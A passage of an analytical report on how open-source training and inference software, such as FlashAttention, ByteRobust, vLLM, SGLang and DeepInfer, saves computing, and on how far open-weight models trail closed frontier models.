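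*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the kernel's speed by dividing the work better among the chip's processors, but it used barely a third of the newer H100's capacity. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi et al., 2024) made better use of the H100 by computing the softmax for one block while the chip multiplied matrices for another, and reached 740 trillion operations a second. By then Nvidia had been selling the H100 for well over a year, and users who depended on FlashAttention had been getting about half the attention speed the chip could deliver.

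FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200. That chip multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100 but calculates exponentials no faster, so the softmax takes as long as the multiplication. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates some of the exponentials with a short polynomial, on parts of the chip that would otherwise have less to do, and skips most of the corrections to the running totals. Its kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations a second. It was up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, the open kernel language, and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN library.

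The advantage over Nvidia did not last. Zadouri and colleagues, some of whom work for Nvidia and Meta, helped the cuDNN team adopt their techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN are about as fast as FlashAttention-4. According to the project's own summary of *FlashAttention-4*, the code was first released eight months earlier. A developer without the open kernel today could download cuDNN, which is free but closed, and lose little speed on the cases both support. But cuDNN might not be as fast if nobody had published the open kernel.

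Recent improvements have been small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a kernel that outperforms FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average. In the kind of attention that language models use, where a token can attend only to earlier ones, the kernel was 8% faster at calculating gradients but 1.5% slower at calculating the attention output.

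A faster attention kernel speeds up only part of the run. If attention takes a share *a* of the training time and the kernel becomes *s* times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

When attention takes 15% of a run's time, a kernel that is 1.3 times as fast makes the run 3.6% faster, and the 7.3% improvement makes it 1% faster. Attention's share rises with longer texts, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. In Dao's measurements for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, FlashAttention-2 raised training speed from 142 to 196 trillion operations a second (1.4 times) with texts of about 2,000 tokens, and from 72 to 220 trillion (3.1 times) with texts of about 8,000. These gains are historical, because the comparison was with software that had no FlashAttention, but they suggest that long-context models would have arrived later, or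 cost much more, without kernels of this kind.

### Recovering from hardware failures

Hardware failures are frequent on large clusters. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's experience of one every 2.78 hours on about 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, a cluster that loses half an hour to each failure wastes 18% of its time, while one that loses five minutes wastes 3%.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, built a system called ByteRobust to shorten these interruptions. Over three months it identified more than 38,000 failures with a clear error message and nearly 6,000 without one, such as jobs that silently stopped making progress. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to find the cause of one silent failure by hand. Standard software may also wait ten minutes or more before it flags a job as stalled.

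ByteRobust checks the machines every few seconds. When it can't tell which machine is at fault, it compares what all the training processes are doing and removes the whole group of machines that behaves differently. This may remove eight machines to get rid of one or two faulty ones, but it wastes less computing time than leaving 9,600 GPUs idle during an investigation. ByteRobust keeps a few spare machines ready with the software already loaded. Each machine also keeps a recent copy of its work in the memory of a machine outside its group, so training can resume without fetching terabytes from remote storage.

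With this system, a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Reflection's published totals for Beam imply roughly 70% for its frequently interrupted pretraining. At 97%, Beam's pretraining would have taken about 16 days instead of 22. The comparison is rough, because Reflection was a young company on newer hardware and some of the lost time may have had other causes. Still, a saving of about a quarter is larger than any recent attention kernel offers.

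Some of ByteRobust's comparisons exaggerate the benefit. Wan and colleagues saved the model's state after every training step and found that Megatron-LM's method, which halts training during each save, cut utilisation by more than half. Nobody would save that often with Megatron-LM. The paper's figures for 16,384 GPUs imply that a step took about 10 seconds and a save 13 seconds, so saving every 100 steps would take little more than 1% of the time. A failure would then destroy eight minutes of work on average, and ByteRobust avoids most of that loss. The comparison of restart times is fairer. After a code change on that cluster, ByteRobust resumed training in 65 seconds, while returning the whole job to the queue took 768 seconds.

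### Public and in-house utilisation

Much of the disagreement about the libraries' importance is about how close they come to leading companies' private software. Reported utilisation is the obvious test, but the choice of formula can raise the result by half. Dao reported 72% for a model with 2.7 billion parameters and texts of about 8,000 tokens. That figure counts attention as if every token attended to every other, though Dao acknowledged that one could halve the attention term. If the model had GPT-3's standard design for that size, the same run would score about 60% with the term halved, and 48% under the 6*N* formula that Reflection used for Beam, which ignores attention.

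| Training run | Software | GPUs | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 175 billion parameters (2024) | MegaScale, in-house | 12,288 | 55% |
| The same model (2024) | Megatron-LM, public | 12,288 | 41% |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B (2024) | In-house, on PyTorch | up to 16,384 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | In-house | 2,048 | about 35% |
| Reflection, Beam (2026) | In-house, from a copy of Megatron-LM | 6,144 | 21% |

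Only the first two rows compare like with like. MegaScale, the training software ByteDance built on top of the public library Megatron-LM, was 1.34 times as fast as that library on the same cluster, so a developer using Megatron-LM would have needed a third more computing for the same run. Part of the gain came from changes to the model's design, which a Megatron-LM user could also have made.

The DeepSeek figure is an estimate from its published totals of 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours, which work out to about 343 trillion useful operations a second per GPU. That is 35% of the H800's peak with 16-bit numbers but only 17% of its peak with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the multiplication. Beam's utilisation is only 21%, but on its newer chips that is about 470 trillion operations a second, more than DeepSeek's. Peak speed has risen faster than the speed at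 which chips can move data, so utilisation tends to fall from one generation of chips to the next even if the software is just as good.

More recent figures from inside large companies are scarce, and Wan and colleagues give only relative ones. While ByteDance's two production models trained, engineers kept replacing the code with faster versions, and utilisation rose by a factor of 1.25 for a conventional model and 1.58 for one with many experts. Wan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to outside developers having already optimised training for conventional models. The public libraries therefore seem to leave companies the most room for improvement on the newest model designs.

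A private advantage of about a third is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2024, when the evidence was best. It may have shrunk since, as DeepSeek's tools and FlashAttention-4 became public, or grown if the leading companies have made improvements that they haven't disclosed. This estimate only compares the public libraries with the best private software. The disadvantage of having no shared software at all could be far larger, but no company has a reason to run the experiment that would measure it.

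### Savings in engineers' time

The libraries save labour as well as computing, and for a large company labour may be most of the saving. *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes faster attention kernels that use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, is a typical case. Its developers started from a published 4-bit version of FlashAttention-4 and connected the result to TorchTitan, so they did not have to rebuild the basic structure or a training framework. They still had to write the kernels for calculating gradients and several optimisations of their own.

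FlashAttention-4 is also easier to modify than earlier versions. Zadouri and colleagues wrote it in a Python-based language, and a kernel that took 55 seconds to compile in the previous version now takes 2.5. They report that people with a few months' experience of GPU programming can now make useful extensions. But making the core kernel faster requires deep knowledge of the hardware and repeated testing, according to *AVO* (2026), in which AI agents attempt the task.

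These savings have mostly gone to users of Nvidia's chips. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of PyTorch functions on Google's TPU chips and found that 44% failed partly or completely. Of those that worked, 81% ran more than ten times slower than on an Nvidia GPU. Only 3% of functions failed in JAX, Google's own library. The tests used small pieces of code and a 2022 version of PyTorch, so they are weak evidence about training a large model today. But they help explain why a developer with unusual chips might have had to write a lot of code that Nvidia's customers got for free.

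The cost of ByteRobust suggests when a company would write its own software. It has about 40,000 lines of code, which the COCOMO formula converts to less than ten person-years of work, or about $5 million at $500,000 a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, the three-month run on 9,600 GPUs cost about $42 million. If cruder software had kept the cluster productive for 80% of the time instead of 97%, the same training would have cost $51 million, so ByteRobust would have paid for itself in one run. A company of that size would write such a system whether or not a free one existed, and a free one would save it at most the $5 million. A start-up that spends $1 million on computing would save about $200,000 from the same improvement, so it would never write the system itself.

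## How much computing inference engines save

An inference engine can save more computing than a training framework can, because a simple program for generating text leaves almost all of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Most of the savings come from serving many users at once and from not repeating work.

### Why memory limits generation

A language model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. On every pass through the model, the chips must read its parameters from memory, which takes as long for one token as for a thousand.

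Suppose four Nvidia H100s run a model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers. The parameters take up 140 GB and the four chips together can read 13.4 TB a second, so reading the parameters once takes at least 10.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.035 milliseconds at peak speed. A single user can therefore get at most 96 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Processing a prompt of 1,000 tokens, called prefill, needs a thousand times as much arithmetic but still only one reading of the parameters. It is therefore limited by arithmetic and takes about 35 milliseconds, compared with over ten seconds to generate 1,000 tokens.

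The remedy is to generate a token for many users in each pass. With two bytes and two operations per parameter, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when the number of users is

$$\frac{\text{peak operations per second}}{\text{bytes read per second}} = \frac{989.4 \times 10^{12}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 295$$

Until then, extra users add very little running time. But each user needs memory for a KV cache, and the chips can run out of it long before they are serving 295 users.

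### Fitting more users into memory

The KV cache holds one key and one value for every token, in every layer and every key-value head. If the model has 80 layers and 8 such heads, each head has size 128, and each number takes two bytes, then one token needs

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 0.33 MB. Early engines didn't know how long an answer would be, so they reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest text they allowed. Reserving 8,192 tokens takes 2.7 GB per user. If a conversation ends after 1,000 tokens, it has used 0.33 GB and wasted the other 88%. The four H100s have 180 GB left after loading the parameters, which is enough for 67 reservations.

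PagedAttention, introduced with vLLM in 2023, removes most of this waste using an idea from operating systems. It divides the memory into small blocks, usually of 16 tokens each, and gives a conversation another block only when it has filled the last one. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, because a table records where each conversation's blocks are and the attention kernel looks them up. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes 63 blocks and wastes space for only eight tokens, so the same chips can hold about 545 conversations instead of 67.

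Serving eight times as many users produces only about four times as much text, because the chips must read every user's cache as well as the parameters on each pass. Going from 67 users to 545 increases the combined size of the parameters and caches from 162 GB to 319 GB, and the time per pass from 12 milliseconds to 24. Total output rises from about 5,500 tokens a second to 22,900, while each user's speed falls by half. The original PagedAttention paper reported a similar gain, two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems at the same response time.

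Newer models make memory management harder because they mix several kinds of attention whose caches differ in size and in how long the engine needs them. vLLM (2026) allocates all these caches from one shared pool of blocks. Its first layout for DeepSeek V4 split the cache into 92 separate pieces, and packing them together saved about 10% of the cache's memory.

Model designers have reduced the cache too, so software is only partly responsible for cheaper inference. LMSYS, the research group where SGLang began, explains in *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) that most of the model's layers keep a detailed cache only for the latest 128 tokens and share a compressed record of everything earlier.

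### Keeping every pass full

An inference engine wastes computing if it starts a group of requests together and waits for all of them to finish, because answers vary in length. If four answers need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the group takes 1,000 passes through the model, which could produce 4,000 tokens but produce only 1,600. Continuous batching, which researchers at Seoul National University introduced in 2022, lets a new request replace a finished one after any pass. All the main engines now use it.

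Long prompts cause a different kind of delay. By default, vLLM serves requests in order of arrival, so one very long prompt can fill pass after pass while short requests wait. The vLLM team limited each request to 512 prompt tokens per pass, which left room for the short ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B300 chips, this raised total throughput by up to 93%. The text speed that 90% of users reach or exceed rose to about 2.3 times its previous level, though the limit makes users with long prompts wait longer for the first word.

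The CPU, which plans each pass, can also hold up the GPU. As kernels get faster, planning takes a larger share of the time. *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！*, an article about the DeepInfer code on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how DeepSeek's engine plans the next pass while the GPU computes the current one. Because planning starts before the current pass has determined which tokens it will produce and which requests will end, the planner reserves space for the possibilities and the GPU corrects the details afterwards. The GPU still has to wait if planning takes longer than the computation.

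### Reusing earlier work

Many requests begin with text that the model has already processed. A coding agent, for example, reads a file, runs a command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The median session in AgentX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that uses records of real coding sessions, has 43 such turns. The median request contains 142,000 input tokens and produces 444 output tokens. According to the vLLM team, over 96% of the input repeats text the engine has already processed.

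An engine that keeps the KV cache from earlier turns has to process only the new part of the prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s, prefill for 142,000 tokens would take at least five seconds at peak speed, even without counting attention. If the engine can reuse 96% of the cache, prefill takes 0.2 seconds. This reuse was central to SGLang's original design. SGLang stores past prompts in a tree that branches where the texts begin to differ, so it can quickly find the longest stored beginning that matches a new request. When memory runs short, it discards branches that nobody has used recently.

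These caches are hard to store because they are so large. In the example, the cache for one 142,000-token session would take up 47 GB, so the four chips could hold only three sessions. vLLM can move caches to ordinary memory and disks, and can share them between machines through Mooncake, an open-source storage system. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that DeepSeek's cache store holds about 100 pebibytes (roughly 113 million gigabytes), and that DeepSeek keeps agents' caches for three days and chatbot users' caches for seven.

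For agents, reuse probably saves more than any other method here, but it does little for someone who asks a single new question.

### Smaller numbers

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Four-bit parameters would shrink the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to 35 GB. A pass for one user would then take a quarter of the time, and the freed memory could hold about 320 more conversations of 1,000 tokens.

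Gains in a busy service are smaller, because the chips also spend time on arithmetic, communication and reading caches. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) compared two levels of precision for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on the same Nvidia chips. Moving from 16-bit attention and 8-bit experts to 8-bit attention and 4-bit experts raised prefill speed by 42%, from 18,471 to 26,156 tokens a second per GPU, and decode speed by 47%, from 9,087 to 13,386.

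Rounding can make a model less accurate. Nvidia says its 4-bit format is comparable in accuracy to higher-precision formats, but it sells the chips that use the format, so a developer would be wise to test each model separately.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to generate more than one token per pass. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The large model keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. The checking rule ensures that its answers are as good as they would have been without the small model.

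If the small model guesses *k* tokens and each has a chance *a* of passing, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

With one guess and a 90% chance of acceptance, this gives 1.9. vLLM developers measured a factor of 1.87 on eight B300s running DeepSeek V3.2 for a single user. One guess per pass, accepted about 90% of the time, raised the speed from 125 to 234 tokens a second.

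A busy server gains less. Checking five guesses for each of 300 users means processing about 1,800 tokens per pass, far more than the 295 at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on an H100. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) notes that past some point, checking takes more time than it saves. DeepSeek's DSpark method therefore estimates how likely each guess is to pass and skips the unlikely ones. According to *DeepSeek's DSpark Gains Velocity*, it checks fewer guesses when the server is busier.

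### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory, large services often run them on different machines. This prevents long prompts from interrupting other users' answers and lets engineers choose the hardware and settings for each phase. DeepSeek uses ordinary eight-chip machines for prefill and groups of 64 to 128 closely linked chips for decode. With a model's experts spread over that many chips, each chip reads fewer parameters per pass.

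The prefill machine has to send the KV cache to the decode machine. For a new 142,000-token prompt in the example, the cache would be 47 GB and take almost a second to send over a 400-gigabit link. The operator also has to balance the two groups of machines. If one prefill machine can process ten requests a second and one decode machine can finish four, the service needs five decode machines for every two prefill machines to keep them all busy. The right ratio changes with the length of the prompts and how much of each prompt is already cached. The vLLM team recommends measuring the two groups separately before combining them.

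It is hard to tell how much the separation saves by itself. In vLLM's test with DeepSeek V3.2, the single-user speed rose from 234 to 262 tokens a second when the developers split eight chips between the two phases, but they also raised the number of guesses from one to three, which probably accounts for some of the gain. A small operator may save nothing, since the smallest deployment that DeepSeek calls efficient has 64 GPUs for each phase.

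### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek's inference engine, DeepInfer, combines these methods in a very large service. PyTorchKR's *DeepInfer* (2026), a Korean PyTorch community's guide to the code and its accompanying documents, says DeepSeek built the engine mainly on vLLM at first and took ideas from SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The October release runs one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. vLLM's instructions for the same model also cover the older H100 and H200 and several AMD chips.

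According to DeepSeek's documents, one cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day. Readers can infer little about the engine's efficiency from that total without knowing the number of chips and the share of tokens that came from the cache.

The reported gains from individual techniques are more informative. DSpark's selective checking reduces the number of guesses checked by about 30%, according to Riley's *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (2026). DeepSeek estimates that this raises throughput by 4% to 7% at its usual load, and Bu reports a measured gain of 6% over always checking five guesses. DeepSeek found a larger gain in speed for individual users. In live service, DSpark delivered each user's text 60% to 85% faster than the previous method of guessing one token, with the same total throughput.

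Another technique, "bounded replay", relies on the design of V4.1-Flash. HelixML's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes the model's 40 layers as 20 that read the prompt and 20 that generate the answer. The second group needs a detailed cache only for the latest 128 tokens, so the engine runs the whole prompt through the first group and just those 128 tokens through the second. DeepSeek says this nearly halves the computation in prefill, which would make prefill almost twice as fast if nothing else took time. When LMSYS added the technique to SGLang, prefill became 1.56 times as fast on Nvidia's H200 and 1.37 times as fast on its newer GB300.

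DeepSeek held back the code that manages the KV cache and balances load between copies of the model, because both functions depend heavily on its internal systems. It also left out the components that connect separate prefill and decode machines, although most of the engine's support for this setup is in place. The published version processes batches of prompts offline and has no server to receive users' requests, so PyTorchKR recommends vLLM or SGLang for anyone who wants to run a service.

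For agents, the cache code may well be the most valuable part of the system, so a competitor can't match DeepSeek's low costs just by downloading DeepInfer. But DeepSeek published a description of how the missing parts work, and vLLM already has public code for storing and sharing caches. An outsider mostly lacks the 100-pebibyte store and the engineers to run it.

Small gains in throughput are worth a lot to DeepSeek, which reports revenue of $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices. If there were enough demand, a 6% gain would bring in another $2.28 per GPU-hour. A GB300 costs about that much to own and run for an hour, according to figures the vLLM team uses.

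### Faster software on the same chips

In the 2026 talk *Co-Evolution*, Collier, who runs the PyTorch Foundation, reported that software improvements had increased DeepSeek-R1's throughput 2.77-fold in six months on the same Nvidia GB300 hardware.

The figure comes from results Nvidia published for MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They compare the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds. In the "server" test, requests arrive at random times and the system must respond within a time limit. In the "offline" test, all requests are available at the start and only total speed counts.

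| Model and test | Tokens per second per GPU, 2025 | Tokens per second per GPU, 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 times |

Collier chose the largest of the four gains. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 ran at half its offline speed under the time limit, but by 2026 it ran only 18% slower than offline. Much of the 2.77-fold gain therefore came from better scheduling under a deadline, and the 1.68-fold offline gain is a better guide to how much the computation itself improved. The cloud company Nebius achieved the top server result with Nvidia's software. Another cloud company, CoreWeave, reported gains of 2 times on the server test and 1.6 times offline over the same period, so the operator's skill matters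 as well as the engine.

The starting point matters even more. GB300 and DeepSeek-R1 were both new to the benchmark in 2025, and engineers had had little time to tune the software for them. Llama 3.1 405B was an older model with a conventional design, and its offline speed rose by only 21%. SGLang shows the same pattern. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports a fivefold gain, from about 2,200 tokens a second per GPU when DeepSeek V4 came out in April 2026 to about 11,200 in June, with each user receiving roughly 50 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* records a gain of 110.5 times in 26 days on an AMD chip. That gain was measured from a stopgap that nobody would have used for a real service, because SGLang's main version couldn't run the model on that chip at launch.

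Software gains can thus rival those from a new generation of chips while a model is new. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* credits its Vera Rubin system with up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300, though that figure also depends on software. Nobody can expect another factor of 2.77 every six months on the same model, but the gains recur because developers keep releasing models with new designs, which need new kernels and scheduling rules. A company with its own engine would have to repeat that work for every model, whereas SGLang users got the fivefold improvement by installing updates.

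### Open and proprietary engines

The vLLM project argues that the private inference engines inside cloud companies, AI laboratories and chip makers are no longer the fastest. In May 2026 the cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM to serve DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times the speed most providers offered for that model. Its service for Qwen 3.5 397B ranked first among the 12 providers measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

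These results show that a company can build a very fast service on an open engine. They are weaker evidence that vLLM is the most efficient engine, because the ranking compares the speed each user sees. A provider that serves 20 users per chip will look slower than one that serves two, even if its engine produces far more text for the money. Speed also depends on the chips and level of precision each provider chooses.

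Direct comparisons are better, but rare. The closest is in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, Simpson's report for the PyTorch Foundation, which put vLLM within 6% of DeepInfer's speed on one DeepSeek model. Even in direct comparisons, "open" can include code that ordinary users don't have. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists the software used in its hardware tests, and one entry for V4.1-Flash on Vera Rubin used a special branch of vLLM with extra patches from Nvidia instead of a normal release. Such improvements often reach the main version later, but a user who installs vLLM today may not match the published speed.

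OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the engines they use for their closed models private, and outsiders can't run those models on vLLM to compare. The vLLM team finds that serving three open-weight models on AgentX is 15 to 106 times cheaper than buying the same number of tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But this compares hardware costs with a retail price, for models that differ in size and quality, so it doesn't measure the efficiency of either engine.

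For open-weight models, the public engines seem close to the best private ones. A developer without any shared engine would be much worse off, though how much worse depends on its engineers. A good team could build paging and continuous batching from the published descriptions and recover a large part of the savings, but it would struggle to keep writing kernels for each new model and chip.

### Why training now needs an inference engine

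Reinforcement learning has made inference engines part of training. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into three stages: generating rollouts, assessing them and training. Assessment and training can process whole texts at once, but generation has to proceed token by token and becomes more limited by memory as the KV cache grows. It therefore benefits from the same methods as a public chatbot.

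Most reinforcement-learning libraries therefore combine an existing engine with an existing training framework. OpenRLHF uses vLLM for rollouts and DeepSpeed for training, slime connects SGLang to Megatron-LM, and verl lets users choose between vLLM and SGLang. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that SGLang and the Miles library could both serve and train DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release.

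During the reinforcement-learning phase of Beam's training, Reflection AI used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs for generation for each one updating the model, so generation occupied 80% to 84% of the GPUs. The whole phase used about 7 million GPU-hours (10,500 GPUs for four weeks). If that proportion held throughout, SGLang ran for 5.6 to 6 million GPU-hours, well above the 3.2 million used for pretraining. Beam is only one model, and developers who do less reinforcement learning will spend a smaller share of their computing on generation.

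If generating rollouts takes 82% of the computing for this phase, an engine that generated them 1.5 times as fast would cut the phase's computing by 27%. The same speedup in the training framework would cut it by 6%. The engine's saving may be smaller when the model is learning to use tools, because a faster engine doesn't shorten the time a rollout spends waiting for a program to finish.

The library that coordinates the stages also affects how much chip time training takes. In the simplest arrangement, the chips that update the model wait for the longest rollout to finish. A library can avoid some of this wait by scoring finished rollouts while others continue, or by letting the engine generate with parameters that are a few steps old. Besta and colleagues built a system that searches for the best arrangement and tested it on up to 256 Nvidia GH200 chips. In a comparison where both systems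 waited for each step to finish, its speedup over verl ranged from 1 to 2.5 times, with a median of 1.49. verl was already widely used, so even users of shared software could still save computing time.

Reinforcement learning also requires more precision than serving a chatbot. Common methods compare a rollout's probability under the updated model with its probability when the engine generated it. An engine and a training framework may round numbers differently, and an engine's rounding can change with the number of users in a batch. The comparison may then count a rounding difference as a change in the model. DeepInfer has an optional mode that makes results independent of the batch, though Riley reports that DeepInfer's features for keeping outputs identical work only on Nvidia's chips.

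## How much the libraries shorten follower lag

Sceptics think that shared libraries have little to do with how far followers trail the frontier, because leaders and followers can download the same version of PyTorch or vLLM on the same day. They think the lag depends on what developers do not share: chips, training data, and the unwritten know-how of researchers who have already trained a large model. Followers also copy new models by working out how developers built them and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

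*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then rivals reverse-engineer it and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. The time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model roughly halved from each era to the next. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, but imitation and distillation are plausible causes of the decline.

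Estimates of training computation also give the sceptics some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 within six months using about one-eleventh of the operations. Better training methods, better data and distillation can explain that difference, but efficient libraries can't, because they reduce the chip time each operation takes, not the number of operations. The comparison also suggests that chips alone do not set the lag.

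However, the sceptics' argument explains differences between developers better than it explains the size of the lag. If everyone uses PyTorch, PyTorch does not explain why one follower is closer to the frontier than another. But losing it might set a start-up back by a year and a company with thousands of engineers by a month, which would increase the start-up's lag behind that company by eleven months.

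### Current estimates of the lag

The most recent estimate, from early December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka finds the day a public closed model first reached its score on an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

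Using a more elaborate method, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated samples of the benchmark results. Requiring a higher score outright would lengthen the lag to six months.

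Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

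Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking in October. Mozilla estimated a general lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, a non-profit. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take people.

| Source | Skill tested | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release, November 2026 | 64 days |
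| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of software tasks | Open-weight models as a group, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
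| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Some of the differences come from when the lag is measured. The lag is smallest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows daily until somebody releases a better one. Epoch's average includes those waiting periods. The choice of test also matters, because followers do worse on long tasks that require a model to plan and keep going, although AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

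The estimates also differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch's general estimate rose from 3 months, for January 2023 to October 2025, to 4 months. Mozilla finds that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months at those rates, but there is little reason to expect the difference in rates to last, because a follower that is copying can move quickly only until it has nothing left to copy.

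Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend either: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The libraries improved greatly over this period, with faster attention kernels, DeepSeek's communication tools and much better inference engines. If library quality were the main influence on the lag, the lag should have fallen steadily. The evidence is weak, though, because the leaders used many of the same improvements and also bought far more chips, which may have cancelled out some of the followers' gains.

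### Open-weight lag as a proxy

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing followers with leaders, because some followers keep their models closed. Meta, for example, did not release the weights of Muse Spark, so a list of open-weight models leaves out the progress Meta made with it. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index in April 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152 less than two weeks later.

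The best open-weight model also comes from different companies at different times, so any one company's lag is usually longer. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026, 175 days after the closed model it matched. Amazon is a huge cloud provider and can surely afford more chips than Moonshot, yet Ergo was almost three times as far behind at release as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies had access to the same public libraries, so the difference must come from something else, such as data, know-how, or how much each company wanted to compete at the frontier.

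Other errors make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, every estimate above measures the lag from April.

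For judging the libraries, three to seven months is a reasonable range for the best followers' lag, though a typical follower is further behind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier gave a similar range of four to eight months, using other people's data.

### Build time and efficiency

A library can let a developer finish its next model sooner in two ways. It saves the *B* years the developer would have spent writing its own software, and it lets the same chips do more training. Let *R* be the developer's efficiency with the library divided by its efficiency with its own software. If *R* is 2, a developer without the library has, in effect, half the chips. If its computing quadruples every year, it makes up that loss in six months. If computing grows by a factor of *g* each year, making up the loss takes ln *R* / ln *g* years.

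The leader (*L*) gains from the library as well as the follower (*F*), and the leader's gain moves the frontier further ahead. The lag therefore shrinks by

$$\left(B_F + \frac{\ln R_F}{\ln g}\right) - \left(B_L + \frac{\ln R_L}{\ln g}\right)$$

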